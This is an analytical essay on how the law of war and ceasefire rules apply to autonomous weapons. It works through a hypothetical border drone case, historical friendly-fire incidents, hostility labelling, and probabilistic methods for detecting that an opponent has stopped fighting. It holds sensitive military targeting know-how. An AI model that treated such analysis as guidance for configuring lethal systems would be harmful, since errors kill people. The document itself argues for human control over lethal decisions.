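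Retreating soldiers do not belong to any of these groups. They can still fight, and they may regroup and return. In February 1991, American-led aircraft destroyed large numbers of Iraqi vehicles on the road out of Kuwait. The Pentagon later defended the attacks in a report to Congress, arguing that the law of war allows attacks on enemy forces whether they are advancing, retreating or standing still. Critics objected that the Iraqis were leaving Kuwait, as the Security Council had demanded. On the Pentagon's reading, the Iraqis would have had to surrender to be protected from attack.

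Surrendering combatants have to make their intention clear. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, infantry can do this by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, pilots by waggling their aircraft's wings, and ships' crews by lowering their flags. But governments disagree even about what a white flag means. The ICRC lists France and Belgium among the states that regard it as a sign of surrender, and the United States and Canada among those that regard it as a request to talk.

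Article 41 also protects anyone whom an attacker *should* recognise as belonging to one of the three groups, so an attacker cannot escape the rule by failing to look. What an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of infantry clearing a trench, who can see and hear that an enemy is helpless when a helicopter crew overhead cannot. The ICRC is more worried about weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity at all. If an army used swarms of these weapons against people, it might be denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

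Soldiers withdrawing under a ceasefire have not surrendered, so Article 41 does not protect them, and they depend on the ceasefire agreement instead. A lawyer might also argue that destroying a departing tank no longer offers the definite military advantage that makes an object a lawful target, but that argument is uncertain because the ICRC treats tanks as military by nature. Software that applied the law of targeting perfectly but had no data about the agreement could keep attacking a withdrawing column.

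### What a ceasefire changes

The main treaty rules on ceasefires are in the Hague Regulations, an annex to the treaty published as *War on Land* (1907). The drafters used the word "armistice" broadly, and lawyers now apply the articles on armistices to ceasefires as well.

- **Article 36:** An armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement. If it has no end date, either side may resume fighting at any time, provided it warns the enemy as agreed.
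- **Article 37:** An armistice can cover the whole war, or only certain forces within a fixed area.
- **Article 38:** The parties must notify the authorities and the troops officially and in good time. Fighting stops immediately after notification, or on the date they have fixed.
- **Article 39:** The parties settle what contact they will allow with and between civilians.
- **Article 40:** If one party commits a serious violation, the other may denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once.
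- **Article 41:** If private individuals break the terms on their own initiative, the injured party may only demand their punishment and, if necessary, compensation.

Article 38 works only if troops can receive news of a ceasefire. Leys imagines an autonomous torpedo launcher, similar to the US Navy's CAPTOR mine, that loses contact with its commanders before a ceasefire and then attacks an enemy warship, perhaps wrecking the peace talks. He compares it to Andrew Jackson's army, which fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after diplomats in Europe had signed a peace treaty. The news eventually reached Jackson's soldiers, but it could never reach a mine that has no receiver.

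Under Article 40, a minor violation does not end the ceasefire, and under Article 41, neither does an attack by a lone villager with a rifle. But the regulations do not define the "serious" violations that can end it, and they have no rule for a machine that keeps following an order its commanders would no longer give. The treaty's preamble does at least reject leaving unforeseen cases to "the arbitrary judgment of military commanders".

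Units can still defend themselves during a ceasefire. The American rules forbid interpreting any international agreement as limiting US forces' right of self-defence. An army with similar rules should therefore cancel its status-based permissions when a ceasefire starts and keep its conduct-based ones, so that automated self-defence can remain lawful during the ceasefire.

This also makes self-defence the obvious justification for anyone who wants to keep attacking. In Al Jazeera's *Gaza, Iran, Lebanon*, a lawyer says it is the most common legal argument made during ceasefires for Israeli strikes on Gaza and Lebanon and American strikes on Iran. He adds that lawyers disagree sharply about how far the right extends.

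### Whether a ceasefire suspends the right to use force or ends it

Lawyers also disagree about whether a state can simply resume fighting after a ceasefire. The Lieber Institute's *Ceasefire in International Armed Conflict* contrasts the views of Dinstein and Christopher Greenwood, a British lawyer. Dinstein believes that the parties to an indefinite ceasefire may resume fighting at will once they have given notice, as Article 36 suggests. Greenwood argues that the modern prohibition on force has changed the law, and that a general ceasefire with no end date has to be a step towards ending the war. The American Red Cross's *Ceasefires IHL Info Sheet 2* takes a similar view to Dinstein's, but adds that the terms of the agreement may restrict the right to resume fighting and that only a peace agreement ends a conflict permanently.

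An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog goes further, arguing that a ceasefire agreement ends the right of self-defence that justified the fighting. It reasons that self-defence requires an immediate need, and that no attack is impending once both sides have agreed to stop. The article cites Dinstein in support, which seems to contradict the Lieber Institute's account of his view. The two accounts probably differ because Dinstein distinguishes a modern armistice, which he thinks ends a war, from a simple ceasefire, which he thinks only interrupts it.

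The argument from immediacy is persuasive when a ceasefire returns all sides to their original positions, but harder to accept when a state has lost territory. *Military Action to Recover Occupied Land* discusses Nagorno-Karabakh, where a 1994 ceasefire left Armenia in control of land that the UN General Assembly regarded as occupied. If an unlawful occupation is a continuing armed attack, the right of self-defence might last for decades. The law is also unclear when fighting has paused but the war has not ended. The Lieber Institute's *Revisiting Application of Jus ad Bellum during an Ongoing International Armed Conflict* (2026) describes the effect of a continuing conflict on the need for a new legal justification as underexplored.

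On Dinstein's view, North could give notice and return to war whether or not the late drone had done any damage. On Greenwood's view, North would probably need to show a new armed attack. The designers of North's battery don't have to choose between these views, because both leave the decision to resume a war to a government. The battery's software should therefore never have permission to make that decision.

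### The cancelled strike of June 2019

In June 2019, President Trump cancelled a strike on Iran when, by his own account, American forces were ten minutes away from hitting three sites. He called the strike "not proportionate" because he was weighing an estimated 150 deaths against the loss of one unmanned surveillance aircraft. The United States said the aircraft had been in international airspace, and Iran said it had been in Iran's.

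Trump's reasoning does not quite match any of the three proportionality rules. The usual rule for states concerns the force needed to stop an attack, and this attack was over. A strike would have needed another justification, such as preventing further attacks, and without one it would have been hard to defend even if nobody had died. The civilian rule would have counted only the civilians among the 150. His comparison of 150 deaths on one side with none on the other is closest to Dinstein's measure.

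Leys reaches a similar conclusion about machines that defend themselves. If an attack threatens an autonomous weapon but no people nearby, and returning fire would endanger people on the other side, proportionality may require the weapon not to fire. He acknowledges that other experts might disagree. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, assumes that an attack on property can be an armed attack. The issue hardly arises in open war, when soldiers may kill an enemy crew to save an empty truck, but it becomes important once a ceasefire has removed the general permission to attack.

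A machine may also be protecting people. If North loses an unmanned radar, its soldiers might be minutes away from an air raid they can no longer detect. The loss would then matter mainly as evidence of what South was about to do. When North's officers decide whether a weapon may defend itself, they should therefore ask who would be in danger without it. They have little reason to let a lone drone over empty ground kill anyone to save itself, but they may have a very good reason to let an air-defence gun next to a barracks do so.

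### The drone that crosses the line at 18:10

Suppose both sides use rules like the American ones, and each declared the other's forces hostile during the war. South launched its drone during the war, and the ICRC's view is that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. That view does not excuse a strike at 18:10, because Article 38 required the fighting to stop at 18:00. The ICRC also expects users to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, and these would include the ceasefire if South's officers knew at 17:50 that it would start at 18:00.

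North may shoot the drone down, because an armed drone searching for targets over North's territory is at least a threat of imminent force. The drone has no crew, but North's operators still have to consider where the wreckage will fall.

North's operators have much less justification for shelling the launch site. Its crew acted before the ceasefire and, as far as they can tell, has done nothing since. Unless there are signs of another launch, conduct-based permission does not cover an attack on the crew. Status-based permission allowed such an attack until 18:00. If nobody has removed that permission from the battery's software, the battery might still fire on the crew after the ceasefire.

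North's government would also struggle to call off the ceasefire under Article 40 of the Hague Regulations if the drone hit nothing, because one late drone is hardly a serious violation. It would have a much stronger case if the drone killed 30 soldiers in their barracks. Article 41 does not strictly apply, since South's officers are not private individuals, but its remedy would fit because nobody in South decided at 18:10 to break the ceasefire. Leys describes a similar modern proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof for "war torts", under which a state whose autonomous weapon fired in mistaken self-defence would owe compensation but would not have to accept moral blame. This could make it easier for both governments to back down.

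Leys questions whether harm from an autonomous weapon is an "armed attack" when no person directly ordered it. He says the International Court of Justice has repeatedly suggested that naval mines do not qualify. That reading seems too strong, because in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003 the court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough to trigger the right of self-defence. If Leys were right, a state could also weaken its opponents' right of self-defence by automating its attacks.

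If North does shell the launch site in the mistaken belief that a larger attack has begun, its good faith will not make the shelling lawful self-defence. Leys explains that the court applies an objective test, so there must really have been an attack that made the response necessary. The state claiming self-defence also has to prove the facts. South may also have trouble doing so, since a drone that sends no data and dives into its target destroys its own record of why it struck. The two batteries could exchange several volleys in the first few minutes, years before a court might work out who was in the right.

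### Whether software can apply these rules

Leys names the roboticist Ronald Arkin as the main advocate of programming weapons to follow all the applicable law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues more modestly that, in a war between regular armies, telling lawful targets from unlawful ones often means recognising objects such as tanks, which machines can do. They can also recognise uniforms and clear gestures of surrender, and the law does not require an attacker to guess at an enemy's hidden intentions. A weapon that may mistake a construction vehicle for a tank is not unlawful in itself, but its commander has to decide whether using it in a particular place is lawful.

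The ICRC says people must make the legal judgments, although machines can carry out technical tasks. Before activating a weapon, the user has to be satisfied that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only with strict limits on the targets, area, duration and number of strikes. Users may also have to choose a weapon that people can call off, if one is available and would reduce the danger to civilians.

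Both positions accept weapons aimed at tanks and missiles in principle, and both expect commanders to restrict where and when these weapons operate. They differ much more over attacks on people. The optimists' evidence is mostly about recognition, and recognising a tank is very different from judging how much its destruction is worth, or whether a government would regard one shell as an armed attack. For now, it seems safer for people to work out the limits and for software to enforce them.

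North's lawyers could turn most of these rules into a short order that takes effect at 18:00: the air defences may destroy an armed drone inside North's airspace if the wreckage is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the battery may not fire across the border without an officer's approval. The software would still have to classify the object correctly as an armed drone, but it would no longer have to judge what South intended or whether the ceasefire was still in force.

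## How systems label others as hostile, and why labels persist

North's new order allows its air defences to destroy an armed drone inside North's airspace. But the radar detects only an object's position, speed and height. Software or an operator has to turn these readings into a hostility label, a category such as unknown, suspect or hostile that everyone on the network then uses when deciding how to treat the object. If the label is wrong or out of date, even sensible rules of engagement may not prevent a mistaken attack.

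### One radar track, from detection to firing

Suppose North's radar picks up South's late drone at 18:07, five kilometres short of the border. The software joins several echoes into a track, a numbered record of one object's movements, and updates it with each radar sweep. NATO forces use a standard set of labels for tracks.

| Label | Meaning | What might lead to it on the border |
|---|---|---|
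| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the track yet | The first few echoes |
| Unknown | The evidence does not settle what the object is | A small, slow object that gives no electronic reply |
| Assumed friend | Probably friendly, judging by its behaviour or origin | An aircraft that took off from one of North's airfields |
| Friend | Confirmed as belonging to one's own side or an ally | A correct encrypted reply |
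| Neutral | Supports neither side | A relief flight on its announced route |
| Suspect | Possibly hostile, judging by its behaviour or origin | An object that took off in South and is heading for a barracks |
| Hostile | Belongs to the opponent or behaves like an attacker | An object that matches the stored profile of South's attack drones |

Each force writes its own criteria for moving a track from one label to another. Common criteria are the object's origin, speed and height, whether it stays in an air corridor, what it transmits, and whether it answers warnings. Software can apply many of these without an operator. South's drone starts as pending, becomes unknown at 18:08 when it fails to answer an electronic challenge, and becomes suspect at 18:09 because it came from South. At 18:10 it crosses the border, its size and speed match a stored profile, and the software labels it hostile.

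In American and NATO air defence, whether a crew may fire depends on a weapons control order as well as the label. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, including unknown tracks. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at tracks they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order. North's crew could therefore launch a missile at a drone under one order, but have to call headquarters about the same drone with the same label under another.

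### Why silence proves little

The electronic challenge comes from a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station or ship transmits a coded question by radio, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Some IFF modes are unencrypted, including one that civilian air traffic controllers also use, while others are encrypted so that an enemy can't easily fake a reply.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can only identify friends. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply might be an enemy, an airliner without military equipment or a friendly aircraft with a fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* notes that a broken or accidentally switched-off transponder could be enough to cause a friendly-fire incident. The system may also fail to identify a friendly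 aircraft if the crew on the ground has not loaded the current codes.

IFF is even less useful in a ceasefire. South's aircraft never had North's codes and will not receive them at 18:00, so a helicopter collecting South's wounded will be no more able than a bomber to give a valid reply to North's IFF signal.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that the airliner was labelled "unknown assumed enemy" almost from take-off, because the regional naval command had directed ships to give that label to "all" tracks that began in Iran.

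Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator then detected a single IFF reply in a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label in the ship's system. The reply did not recur. It may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had set the equipment to query the area near the airfield and had to adjust it by hand to follow a departing plane.

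The ship's computers recorded the airliner climbing steadily, but in the last half-minute before the decision to fire, a petty officer reported that it was descending. Navy medical experts suggested that this was "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a story misperceives the evidence against it. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking the screen in front of him. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. The captain, Will Rogers, had known of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

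Aegis, the ship's combat system, worked as designed, and its sensor data were accurate. People labelled the aircraft an F-14, and a person decided to fire.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the F-14 mistake had not been critical. Without it, the airliner would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was defending the captain, but his argument is also a serious criticism of the labels. If a crew has to treat an unidentified aircraft like an enemy fighter, the aircraft is in danger until its pilots show that it is harmless, and the pilots of Flight 655 did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

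The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported 290 deaths and no plans for disciplinary action. In endorsing the inquiry, senior officers called for changes to the order about "all" tracks from Iran, a more formal process for designating targets, research on stress, and displays that show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first publicly described the airliner as diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

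### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Automation played a much larger part in two shootings during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that classifies the objects it tracks and displays the results to its crew. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the missile's symbol coming straight at them, fired in self-defence and killed both men on board the jet.

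The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the software's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and should have been much narrower. The Tornado's descent met them. Its IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which isolated the battery's crew from headquarters and left them with little idea of what else was in the air. The inquiry calls this isolation "autonomous" operation, but the term does not mean that the battery fired without its crew.

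The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Its recommendations included research on the Tornado's IFF faults and closer airspace coordination. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

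Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, recounts how one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a coordination centre, which also labelled it a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. According to a summary of the military's report, the operators became "increasingly confident" as their errors matched, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

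The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, but the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF mode, sharing more data between air defences and giving operators more control. According to the US Army Research Laboratory, friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with two aircraft out of eleven targets.

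Even rare errors matter when so many friendly aircraft are flying. If software wrongly labelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, 41,000 sorties would produce about four false missile labels alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the labels would be wrong. In a ceasefire that both sides were observing, there would be no real missiles, so every missile label would be false even though the software was no less accurate on each flight.

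### How a label outlives its evidence

Threat profiles can remain in use after the war they were written for has changed. The Patriot cases are good evidence that profiles can fail to match the actual threat. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had reduced officers' ability to follow other air traffic. The physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times that, with Iraq's air force grounded, Patriot crews had no reason to fire at any aeroplane. A rule against firing at aeroplanes would not alone have protected the two jets, since Patriot had labelled both as missiles. Profiles from open war could plausibly also cause attacks after a ceasefire if nobody has the job of changing them, but this is an inference.

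Networks can spread a mistake. In the F/A-18 case, crews reinforced each other's wrong label. If two systems each make the same mistake once in 100 tracks and their errors are independent, both will make it on the same track only once in 10,000. But if they use the same profile, the second system may repeat almost every mistake of the first, so its agreement is very little evidence that the label is right. Sharing data can also correct errors, and the British inquiry thought a wider picture would have helped the Tornado's attackers recognise it. Another danger is that one system could withdraw a label while others keep their copies. This is an inference from how networks work, and neither Patriot inquiry describes it.

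Operators' trust in the display is well documented in the Patriot cases, but the Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake by trusting their colleagues' reports over a correct display. In all of these cases, people accepted an early label and did not go back to the evidence for it.

An order can also label an object as hostile without any evidence about that particular object. The instruction covering "all" tracks from Iran is a documented example, and an open-ended declaration that an entire force is hostile has the same effect. None of these cases involved a declaration that stayed in a weapon's software after a ceasefire, so that danger is also an inference.

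### Misidentifications since 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected and the jet was lost. The missile fired at the second jet narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew tagged the jets "unknown" and then mistook them for cruise missiles like those the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing at American ships.

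Because of faulty equipment, the operators lacked much of the evidence that could have corrected the mistake. The data link between ships and aircraft was down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists recurring IFF faults on the ship, including "stale IFF video", presumably meaning that old signals stayed on the display. An officer said the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. According to The Washington Times (2025), the operators had just started their shift and did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning.

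Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew's over-reliance on the ship's technology but put most of the blame on the commanding officer, who decided to fire. Automation's documented role was therefore giving people poor information. People were also slow to correct the mistake. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the shooting.

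Much less is known about the loss of three American F-15E jets over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account, based on unnamed sources, that Kuwaiti forces declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar and that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down all three. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that congressional researchers also list the losses as friendly fire. None of these accounts explains whether software helped choose the label.

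### How well people judge hostility

Comparing autonomous systems with human judgment is misleading if one assumes that people usually identify targets correctly. In 1994, two American fighter pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq to identify them by eye. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people, as Newdick recounts.

Soldiers have made similar mistakes. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) examined how American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan judged whether someone was showing hostile intent. It attributed errors to the vague definition of an "imminent" threat in the rules of engagement and to weaknesses in training and leadership. In Afghanistan, checkpoint and convoy protection, searches (including night raids) and air strikes killed 2,050 civilians from 2008 to 2013, about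 70% of the civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces. These operations often depend on judging intent, but the public figures do not show how many of the 2,050 died because of a misjudgment.

*When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) draws on more than 75 interviews about American, British, French and German practice in Afghanistan, and describes troops killing civilians who were digging irrigation ditches, running away or driving too close to a convoy. In one case, American soldiers shot a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can because insurgents used such containers to make bombs, but he had no weapon or bomb-making materials. The soldiers were also ready to label people they had not yet seen as hostile. A journalist on the patrol said that they asked permission to shoot whoever came to collect the body, and their commanders refused.

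These mistakes resemble the Tornado case because in both, an innocent action matched an overly broad idea of a threat. Gaston found that troops went through a "learning curve" that reduced some of the errors, and the Harvard clinic credits stricter orders from commanders with helping to reduce civilian deaths. But one British soldier told Gaston that a very narrow right of self-defence meant a much higher risk of soldiers coming home in body bags.

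The available evidence is not enough to say whether people or machines are more accurate overall. The 18% figure for Patriot is the share of all its engagements that were mistaken attacks, but the studies of soldiers don't record how many times soldiers judged someone's intent. Human and machine errors do differ in how they spread and how people correct them. Training thousands of soldiers to recognise farm work can take years, whereas an army can send a narrower missile profile to every battery in a day, though it can distribute a bad one just as fast.

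### Keeping labels up to date

The inquiries' findings suggest four changes to how software stores labels: expiry dates, separate records for identity and permission, a list of the evidence, and a review when a ceasefire starts. All four could slow the defence against a real attack, and a delay can have severe consequences. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after its crew had failed to treat the aircraft as a threat in time. The US Navy responded by stressing in its rules that commanders did not have to wait until someone shot at them, and the Vincennes was operating under those rules a year later.

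A label with an expiry date lapses unless a sensor or an operator renews it. Suppose North needs 20 seconds to restore a lapsed label. In that time, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 560 metres, which North can probably tolerate, but a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres. An attacker could also hide behind a hill until the label expired. It therefore makes sense to let the label on an incoming missile last throughout its short flight, and to put expiry dates on artillery positions and launch sites, whose labels might otherwise stay in a database for months.

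Letting a hostile label expire helps only if the system has less permission to fire under the label that replaces it. On the Vincennes, the F-14 label could have expired when the military IFF reply failed to reappear, but the airliner would then have gone back to "unidentified assumed hostile", which in Crowe's view required the same treatment.

This is easier if the software stores identity and permission separately. At 18:01 South's battery still belongs to South, so relabelling it "neutral" would be false and would hide information that North needs if the war resumes. North can keep the identity and remove the permission to attack, with one change that covers every target in South. The extra check takes almost no time, but if the permission record is wrong or a weapon cannot reach it, the weapon may fail to fire at a real attacker. North could store a narrow permission for self-defence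 in the weapon itself, but that would not solve the Tornado problem, because the false missile label triggered the crew's right to defend themselves.

Each label could also come with a record of which sensor supplied the evidence and when, which criteria the object met, and whether the label was passed on from another system. Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, might then have seen that the label "F-14" was based on one reply, received several minutes earlier. In the F/A-18 case, operators could have seen from such a record that the two Patriot batteries had similar software, so their labels were not independent evidence. But records take time to read, and Crowe already thought that Rogers needed help picking out the crucial information on his displays. A crew with one minute to decide could probably use only the age of the evidence and the number of independent sources. Allies may also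 be unwilling to share details that reveal what their sensors can do.

A forced review would require North's operators to reconsider every hostile label when the ceasefire starts. One operator reviewing 60 labels at 30 seconds each would finish at 18:30, ten minutes after South's drone had run out of power. Four operators would finish in seven and a half minutes. They could check fixed sites before 18:00, but moving objects would have to wait until then. South would know when North's crews were busiest, so North would have to keep some operators watching for new attacks while the others reviewed the old labels. The review should also cover sensor faults, so that operators don't repeat the mistake of the Gettysburg's new shift, which confirmed a label without knowing that the IFF was broken.

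## Recognising that an opponent has stopped, withdrawn or surrendered

North's operators can remove old mistakes by reviewing their hostile labels, but they still won't know whether South has stopped fighting. They need new evidence, which can come from messages, the conduct of South's forces, or the gestures of individual soldiers.

### Messages, conduct and gestures

Messages include ceasefire notices, orders that one side's headquarters shares with the other's, and signals the two sides have agreed in advance, such as a call on a fixed radio frequency. A message can give information that sensors can't, such as a start time or an intention. But an enemy can forge a message or send it in bad faith, and a headquarters that sends one sincerely may not have reached all its own units.

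North's sensors can observe South's conduct without South's help, detecting when guns stop firing, vehicles drive away or radars go off the air. Most of this conduct is ambiguous. A unit that leaves may be going home or regrouping, and radar crews may switch off because the war is over or because they fear a weapon that homes in on their signal. In *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová reprints an article from The Verge that describes one such weapon, the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that can circle for up to nine hours looking for air-defence radars. Crews often turn their radars off to avoid such weapons, so South's radars could be off because of North's own drones.

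The law permits a force to feign retreat or inactivity as a ruse, but it forbids feigning surrender in order to kill, which is perfidy.

Gestures can be just as hard to interpret. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) notes that there is no definitive list of signs of an intention to surrender. In one of its examples, 40 soldiers lay down their weapons and walk towards an enemy trench. When they are 50 metres away, 20 of them start to run. They may be attacking, or they may be escaping fire from their own side. It also matters whether anyone had told them to approach slowly.

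### How much each piece of evidence adds

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability as evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if South has stopped ÷ probability of the evidence if South is regrouping)

Suppose North's intelligence officers think there is a 30% chance that South has truly stopped and a 70% chance that it is regrouping. The figures below are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other whichever explanation is true.

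| Evidence | Probability if stopped | Probability if regrouping | Ratio | Chance that South has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 30% |
| Six quiet hours | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 49% |
| Movement away from the border | 0.7 | 0.35 | 2 | 66% |
| Authenticated notice | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 97% |

The starting odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Six quiet hours multiply them by 2.25, giving odds of 0.96, or a probability of 49%.

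The notice adds far more than the conduct does. On its own, it would raise the estimate from 30% to 89%. If North expected a notice after seeing the quiet and the movement, and none arrived over a working channel, the estimate would fall from 66% to 9%. If someone was jamming the channel, the missing notice would change the estimate very little.

Quiet and movement are partly the same observation, because a battery on the road can't fire. If every unit that moved away was also quiet, the two together would double the odds instead of multiplying them by 4.5, and North's estimate would be 46%, not 66%. Waiting longer may not help much, because a unit that is short of shells could be quiet all day. With the notice added, the estimate would still reach 94%, so wrongly treating quiet and movement as independent matters much less once there is a message.

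The result depends heavily on the 0.05 chance that a regrouping opponent would send a valid notice. Authentication makes forgery harder, but it doesn't show that the sender is sincere. If North's officers thought a regrouping South would send a genuine but deceitful notice three times in ten, the notice would raise their estimate from 66% to only 86%.

### Detecting a change in the firing

North's software doesn't have to wait for a fixed six-hour period to end. It can update a running score every hour using the cumulative sum method, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s for quality control:

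*S*(*t*) = max{0, *S*(*t* − 1) + ln[*P*(*x* | stopped) ÷ *P*(*x* | fighting)]}

Here *x* is what North observes in hour *t*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score rises when the observation is more likely after a halt than during fighting, and falls when it is less likely. Because the score can't go below zero, weeks of earlier shelling do not delay detection of a halt. The software reports a halt when the score reaches a threshold.

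Suppose that South's battery fires in half of all hours during the fighting, but in only one hour in 1,000 after a real halt. A quiet hour then adds 0.69 to the score, and an hour with any firing subtracts 6.2. If the hours are independent, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Quiet hours needed to report a halt | Average time to a false report while the fighting continues |
|---|---|---|
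| 2 | 3 | 14 hours |
| 4 | 6 | 126 hours (about 5 days) |
| 6 | 9 | 1,022 hours (about 6 weeks) |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 delays the report by three hours and makes false reports about eight times rarer. With these figures, a single stray shell sends the score back to zero. If engineers expected accidental firing to be more common after a halt, say in one hour in 50, they would subtract only 3.2 for an hour with firing, so one shell would delay the report less.

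This method can detect that the firing has stopped, but not why, so North's officers would still need to weigh the other evidence.

### How sure North needs to be

North can make two mistakes: firing on an opponent who has stopped, and holding fire against one who has not. Call their costs *F* and *H*, and let *p* be the probability that South has stopped. The expected cost of firing is *p* × *F*, and the expected cost of holding fire is (1 − *p*) × *H*. Holding fire is the better choice when

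*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *F*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, North should hold fire once *p* passes 50%, which in the example happens when South's units move away. If holding fire against a real attacker is nine times as bad as firing on an opponent who has stopped, the threshold is 90%, and only the notice raises *p* that high. If firing on an opponent who has stopped is instead four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, so North should hold fire even at the starting estimate of 30%.

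The right threshold therefore depends on the weapon. Shelling South after it has stopped could restart the war, so North's counter-fire battery should stop firing even if the evidence that South has stopped is fairly weak. North's air defences should stay ready to destroy incoming armed drones even at 97% confidence that South has stopped, because staying ready carries little risk and letting a real attack through could kill a barracks full of soldiers.

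Officers can choose the threshold for the cumulative sum in a similar way. If the fighting went on for another 20 days, North could expect about four false reports of a halt at a threshold of 4, and probably none at 6. If each false report meant that one volley went unanswered, officers might reasonably accept four of them in order to detect a real halt three hours sooner.

People have to set these values, since no sensor can measure how much a broken truce matters. Once the two governments have agreed a ceasefire, an order should override the software's estimates. The estimates are therefore most useful when South pauses without announcing it, or when a notice may be on its way.

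### Sparrow's argument about surrender

A soldier who raises his hands in front of a drone may have only a few seconds to surrender and no way to send a message. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues that autonomous weapons will struggle to recognise surrender even if they can reliably tell military targets from civilian ones.

To recognise a surrender, software has to identify soldiers and also detect whether they have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up. It also has to take account of context. Signals vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention. According to Sparrow, people who surrender intend to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, and to show this so clearly that the enemy would be negligent to miss it. Because some surrenders are false, the weapon would have to judge whether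 these intentions are real.

Sparrow's argument about perception is now more dated than his argument about context. He wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving vehicle across a range of environments, and he expected recognising surrender to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Drones in Ukraine can now follow a chosen vehicle through the last seconds of flight, though that is much easier than judging what a soldier intends. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, makes a similar point about context in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, warning that the weapons do not understand contextual signals as a person does.

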